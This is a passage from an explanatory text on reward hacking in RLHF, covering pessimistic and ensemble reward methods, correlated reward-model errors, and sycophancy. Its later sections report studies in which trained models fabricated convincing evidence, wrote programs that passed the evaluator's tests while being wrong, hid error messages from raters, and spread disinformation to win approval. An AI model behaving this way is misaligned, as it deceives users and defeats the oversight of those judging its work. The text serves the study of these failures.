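The formula can't be applied directly when training changes the whole network, because φ then changes too. The spread of an ensemble's scores is a practical substitute for the confidence interval, but it has no comparable guarantee. Five models can give similar scores to a response even when it resembles nothing in the comparison data. Pessimism also penalises good responses that are unfamiliar, as in the earlier example of correcting a user's mistaken assumptions.

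*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) achieves pessimism without an ensemble. It trains the policy against an adversary that chooses the reward function to minimise the policy's advantage over a baseline policy while keeping the Bradley–Terry loss low. The chosen reward function is therefore bad for the policy but still fits the preference data.

This is equivalent to adding an imitation loss to DPO, if we can exchange the order in which the policy and the adversary optimise. For any reward function, the best policy's average reward minus its KL penalty is λ log Z(x). If we write the reward of a baseline response y₀ in terms of the policy's probabilities, as in DPO, and subtract it, the λ log Z(x) terms cancel and leave −λ log π(y₀ | x) plus a constant. Minimising this makes the baseline responses more probable, as imitation training does. In practice these are usually the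 responses that raters preferred, so the added loss should help with the problem that Rafailov and colleagues found in DPO, where the preferred response can become less probable during training.

### An ensemble for direct preference optimisation

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies ensembles to DPO. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To combine the policies, PEPO adjusts their probabilities to a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results to add up to one.

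Suppose there are two possible responses, one honest and one fabricated. One policy fabricates 60% of the time, and two others each do so 5% of the time. Ignoring the adjustment, the lowest probabilities across the three policies are 5% for the fabrication and 40% for the honest response, so the combined policy fabricates 5/45 = 11% of the time. Averaging the three policies would give a fabrication rate of 23%.

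The system can sample from the combined policy without adding up the probabilities of all possible texts, which would be infeasible. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability the sampled policy gives it. If it rejects the response, it draws again. In the example, if it draws from the first policy, it accepts a fabrication with probability 5/60 and always accepts the honest response. Prompts on which the policies disagree take more attempts, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" after too many failures.

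Their guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy being compared with PEPO's, measured by

C\* = the average, over that policy's responses, of (the policy's probability ÷ the probability in the data).

If the best response makes up 10% of the data, C\* is 10 for a policy that always gives that response. Ordinary DPO's guarantee depends on the largest value for any policy, which would be a million if some response appeared once in a million samples.

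This guarantee has little bearing on real language models. It applies to a finite list of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. Even with one prompt and ten responses, it requires 27 policies for 95% confidence, while the experiments worked best with two or three. Using more policies gave worse results in some cases because each policy had less data.

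The experiments are more persuasive. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. With Llama 3.1 8B, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons at its best epoch, compared with 69.7% for DPO with an imitation loss and 70.7% for a DPO variant with a chi-squared penalty. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 72.4% and 82.8%. PEPO has to run several policies to generate each answer. The large experiments combined the policies' probabilities one token at a time, a faster approximation that the theory doesn't cover.

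*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on a fixed dataset, using DPO with a stronger pull towards the reference policy, could engage in more reward hacking when they later continued learning from new responses. A three-model ensemble supplied both the reward and the measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports that reducing rewards where either models or human raters disagreed cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, though the tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, not language models.

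### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring a response with five reward models takes five times as much memory and computation as scoring it with one. Fine-tuning five reward models takes fairly little compute, but pretraining five large language models just to make their errors differ would take an extremely large amount.

*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several methods that need less compute. In a *shared backbone*, the models use one network to represent the response, and each has its own final layer. With a representation of 4,096 numbers, five linear final layers add only about 20,000 weights. If the backbone is frozen, the layers can differ only in how they weight the features it provides, so none can detect a flaw that it does not represent.

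*Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) allow more variety among the models in an ensemble. Each model adds its own small correction to the backbone's weight matrices, stored as the product of two thin matrices. A full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 correction needs 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers. PEPO also uses adapters.

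WARM, a method published by Ramé and colleagues in 2024, averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single model. For linear final layers on the same frozen backbone, this is identical to averaging the scores:

½(η₁ + η₂) · φ = ½(η₁ · φ + η₂ · φ).

For whole networks, averaging the weights is only roughly equivalent to averaging the scores, and only if the networks are similar enough for the averaged weights to form a working model. Scoring then takes no more compute than with a single model. But the averaged model gives only one score, so developers can't take the lowest of several scores or penalise disagreement between them.

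All three methods normally start from one pretrained model, so their ensembles lack the varied pretraining that worked best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Regularising a single reward model may be a better use of a small budget, since InfoRM and Yang and colleagues' text loss both mostly outperformed ordinary ensembles in the comparisons described earlier.

### How quickly averaging reduces the error

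Suppose developers average n reward models and then find the optimal policy for a given KL coefficient. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this policy's average true reward approaches that of the policy they would get by optimising the true reward itself as n grows. The gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2).

The proof first shows that the gap is at most a constant, which depends on λ, times the typical size of the reward model's error on the base policy's responses. The rest follows from the fact that averaging reduces independent errors. If the models' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the average of n models has an error with standard deviation 1/√n. Four models halve the typical error, and 100 models reduce it to a tenth.

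The theorem assumes that scores are bounded and that the models are independent draws from the same training process. It also assumes that this process is unbiased, meaning that the mean score over infinitely many training runs would equal the true reward for every response. Models trained on one dataset are not independent in this sense, because they share its random errors as well as its biases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) calculates how correlated errors can make a large ensemble equivalent to only a few independent models.

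The assumption that reward models are right on average is even harder to defend. The overuse of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment is a counterexample. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

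## Errors that all the reward models share

In the earlier example of fabricated answers, averaging five reward models cut one model's 3-point error to 0.6 points. If all five had shared that error, their scores would have matched and the average would still have been 3 points too high. Most errors are partly shared and partly peculiar to one model, so adding models removes only part of the error.

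### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

Let J be the number of models. Assume that each model's error averages zero and has variance σ², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is 1/J² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of the average error is

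σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, this is σ²(0.2 + 0.48) = 0.68σ². Five independent models would bring it down to 0.2σ². The *effective size* of an ensemble is the number of independent models that would reduce the variance equally:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

If the errors of five reward models each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.6, averaging the models reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models would. Twenty such models are equivalent to 1.61 independent ones, and a hundred to 1.66. The equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ = 1.67, because the variance of the average never falls below 0.6σ².

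In an earlier example, the true reward and the error both had a variance of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses had an average true reward of 2.29 with one reward model and 3.24 with a perfect one. Using five models with correlated errors raises the average from 2.29 to 2.50, and using an unlimited number raises it to 2.56. Five models with independent errors would reach 2.96.

Shared error matters more as optimisation gets stronger. Afrin and Shihab proved that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best-scoring of K responses is overrated by at most

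√(2v log K)

on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. With σ² = 1, an unlimited ensemble with a correlation of 0.6 reaches the same limit after 10 candidates as five independent models reach after 1,000.

### What disagreement misses

To see what disagreement measures, write each model's error as c + u, where c is common to all the models and u is the model's own. The average error then has a variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J. When the models disagree, only u is responsible, because c moves all their scores together. If we measure disagreement by the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, its expected value is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J. For three ensembles of five models whose total error variance is 1:

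| Variance of shared error | Variance of each model's own error | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The ensemble whose members disagree least has the largest error. Disagreement can also be high when nothing is wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, warns that the arbitrary constant in each model's scores can inflate the spread between models.

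No calculation that uses only the models' scores can identify an error that all the models share. If the scores are consistent with a true reward q and errors e₁ to e_J, they are equally consistent with a true reward q + h and errors e₁ − h to e_J − h, where h is any function of the response. For example, if five models all give a flattering answer 4 points, it may deserve 4, or it may deserve 1 and all five may overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab conclude that developers need either an outside measure of quality or extra assumptions about the errors.

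Disagreement among an ensemble's members is a weak guide to its error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to judge summaries, starting all the members from the same pretrained language model. They treated the labels from a reward model trained on the full human dataset as correct, then measured how well the variance of the ensemble's predictions tracked its error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42, which explains roughly 13% of the variation in error. When they selected 4,096 comparisons for training, choosing those on which the members disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random.

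Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretraining made the models too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that varied pretraining helps, which fits that suspicion. But their test compared the ensemble with another reward model, so it could not detect errors that both had learned from the raters.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a more varied group of nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective size of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, the effective size was 2.0, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, compared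 with 92.7% for a majority vote of all nine.

The most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more correlated. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and this answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because the majority among the 100 people was often narrow. But even on pairs where at least 80 of them agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

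Kohli estimates that panels of people have an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the language models. For this estimate, Kohli draws ten labels at random from the same 100 that define the correct answer, so it would not reveal a bias that most people share.

### Measuring shared error from outside

An outside measure of quality, or *anchor*, reveals error that all the reward models share, but the anchor's own errors distort the result. Suppose the anchor's score is q + a, where q is the true reward and a is the anchor's error. Subtracting this from the ensemble's average score leaves e − a, where e is the ensemble's average error. If a and e are independent, the variance of the difference is Var(e) + Var(a), so the anchor's noise is indistinguishable from error shared by every reward model.

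Afrin and Shihab's correction uses two anchors with errors a₁ and a₂. It takes the covariance of the two differences:

Cov(e − a₁, e − a₂) = Var(e) − Cov(e, a₂) − Cov(a₁, e) + Cov(a₁, a₂).

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's, the last three terms are zero and only Var(e) remains. In a simulation where the true value was 0.625, one anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

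The assumption about the anchors is a strong one, because bias in just one anchor can hide the shared error completely. Suppose the ensemble and the first anchor overrate flattery by the same amount, and the second anchor does not. The error then cancels in the difference e − a₁, so it adds nothing to the covariance. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate reward model, rather than two related language models.

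Audits of real reward models show how hard it is to find suitable anchors. Measured against a held-out reward model from a fourth family, an ensemble of four models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5. This measurement counts the held-out model's own errors as shared error, so the true effective size may be higher. When two small language models each wrote 32 candidate responses per prompt, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overrating of the chosen response by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other. The shortfall in quality compared with the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%.

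Another audit compared two possible anchors, reward models built on Llama and Mistral. Their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they tended to rank responses in opposite orders on the kind of task where developers most need reward models. Exact checks can fail too. On a set of programming problems, the small language model's programs failed every test, so the tests could not show which programs were better.

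A third audit used five reward models and 120 mathematics problems with known answers. Choosing the candidate with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better. Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their estimate of shared error into a guaranteed limit on the damage. With 80 pairs of responses, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they calculate that a tight one would need around 100,000.

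### Errors that begin with the raters

If reward models all learn from the same people, they will all learn those people's mistakes, even if developers vary the models' pretraining, architecture and random seed.

One shared error is a preference for *sycophancy*, which means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's views. They used these features to predict which responses the raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although the raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the chance of a response being preferred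 by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, with five judging each pair, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the beliefs in question and had no access to the internet, so they chose sycophantic answers because they were misled, not because the answers agreed with their own views.

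More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three datasets agreed with the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

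The datasets diverged where the user was wrong. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Five reward models trained on Chatbot Arena would probably all learn to favour agreement with such claims. Adding a model trained on Community Alignment might reveal the problem through disagreement between the models, so varying the raters may be as useful as varying the pretraining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model could learn to favour agreement in general from cases where the user was right.

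ChatGPT's users encountered the problem in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28 because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI explained on May 2 that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on people's immediate reactions.

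### When training makes the raters less reliable

Optimisation can also increase the raters' errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. RLHF raised the share of outputs that people accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output.

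| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs also became harder to read, so people relied on running a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set, but people could easily see that it was wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so their mistakes were not due to laziness.

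People judging an agent's work may also see only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the rater sees. Suppose not attempting the installation is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −1, and one with a hidden error is worth −3 because the user won't know to fix it. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid an error and a 90% chance that it never tried. The rater therefore values the empty log at −0.3, above the visible error at −1. An agent trained with reward models based on such judgments will learn to hide its errors, however many raters and reward models there are.

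Lang and colleagues considered raters for whom what they see depends only on what happened. They proved that a policy that is optimal for such ratings but not for the true reward has at least one of two faults. It leads raters to overestimate its work more than a truly optimal policy would, or it sacrifices true reward to stop them underestimating its work. An agent with the second fault might fill the log with details that nobody wants, to prove that it did the job.

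Modelling what the raters can see helps. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the raters' beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings were compatible with several reward functions. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so we can't learn from comparisons how much people would mind the suppression.

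The same pressure appears when the goal is an audience's approval rather than a rater's. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Vote share rose by 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation, and engagement rose by 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so the largest may partly reflect a low starting level, and real audiences might react differently from simulated ones. But a reward model that predicted this audience's approval perfectly would have encouraged the same deception.

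### Possible outside checks

*Verifiable outcomes* have the best evidence behind them. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of estimated approval, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. However, an outcome check only catches the errors it tests for. The reward in the programming experiment was also an automatic check, and the model learned to pass two simple tests without writing correct programs. Even passing a full set of tests doesn't make a program readable or secure, and some tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, can't be tested this way.

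*Experts with enough time* can judge more of what matters. The correct answers in the question-answering experiment came from three to five people who read each passage without a time limit. Such labels are expensive, so developers might use a few of them to correct a cheap AI labeller. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out how far this can go. Let r be the correlation between the training signals from the AI's labels and the human ones. With n human labels and unlimited AI labels, an unbiased correction leaves a variance of at least

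(1 − r²) × σ²/n,

where σ² is the variance of the signal from a single human label. If r is 0.8, this is 0.36σ²/n, so 1,000 expert labels are worth at most about 2,800, however many AI labels the developers add. Frankel and colleagues get more from the AI labels by accepting some of their bias. If the squared bias is as large as the remaining variance, correcting only half of it halves the expected squared error. Both calculations treat the human labels as the truth, so a mistake that the experts and the AI have in common stays in place.

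With *delayed judgments*, people would rate a response after living with its consequences. A user who discovers a week later that the software was never installed can report the hidden error, and someone who acted on flattering advice may regret it. None of the experiments described here tested this. Later outcomes also depend on luck and other people's decisions, and a user who still believes a false answer will remain satisfied with it.

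*Assisted raters* use tools or other AI systems that, for instance, criticise a response, generate tests or break a task into smaller parts. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such help has not tested it against subtle, misleading errors, and the correlated mistakes in Kohli's panel suggest that an AI assistant may miss the same errors as the policy. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the policy about what they can't see, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee honest answers. An AI judge that replaces the rater has its own biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges with different written criteria. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played them down.

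Each of these checks is also a proxy, and a policy optimised against it will start to exploit its errors. Keeping some checks out of training delays this, but developers who repeatedly use a check to choose between models are also optimising against it, though more slowly.

### How much good an imperfect preference can do

Raters don't have to be right about everything for a model to improve. Suppose a policy's answers are accurate half the time and flattering half the time, independently. Accuracy is worth 1 point and flattery costs 0.2, but the raters, and so every reward model, give flattery 0.3 points. The optimal policies under a KL penalty are:

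| Policy | Accurate | Flattering | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 50% | 0.40 |
| λ = 1 | 73% | 57% | 0.62 |
| λ = 0.25 | 98% | 77% | 0.83 |
| λ = 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |

The true reward falls at the end, but even the most heavily optimised policy is twice as good as the base policy. The raters' mistake does little harm because they are right about the feature that matters more.

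Sharma and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this. Best-of-n with Claude 2's reward model made the language model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, although reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy. The reward model also worked better when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored, so it could partly detect the sycophancy that it otherwise rewarded.

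The argument depends on the policy being able to improve in ways that raters recognise. If the policy in the example could never answer a question accurately, optimisation could only add flattery, and the true reward would fall from −0.1 to −0.2 while the score doubled. Wen and colleagues' results resemble this case, since approval rose while correctness hardly changed. On the hardest misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study, a model told to be sycophantic generated 4,096 answers for each, and the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. The figure was about 25% with a judge that always ranked truthful answers first.
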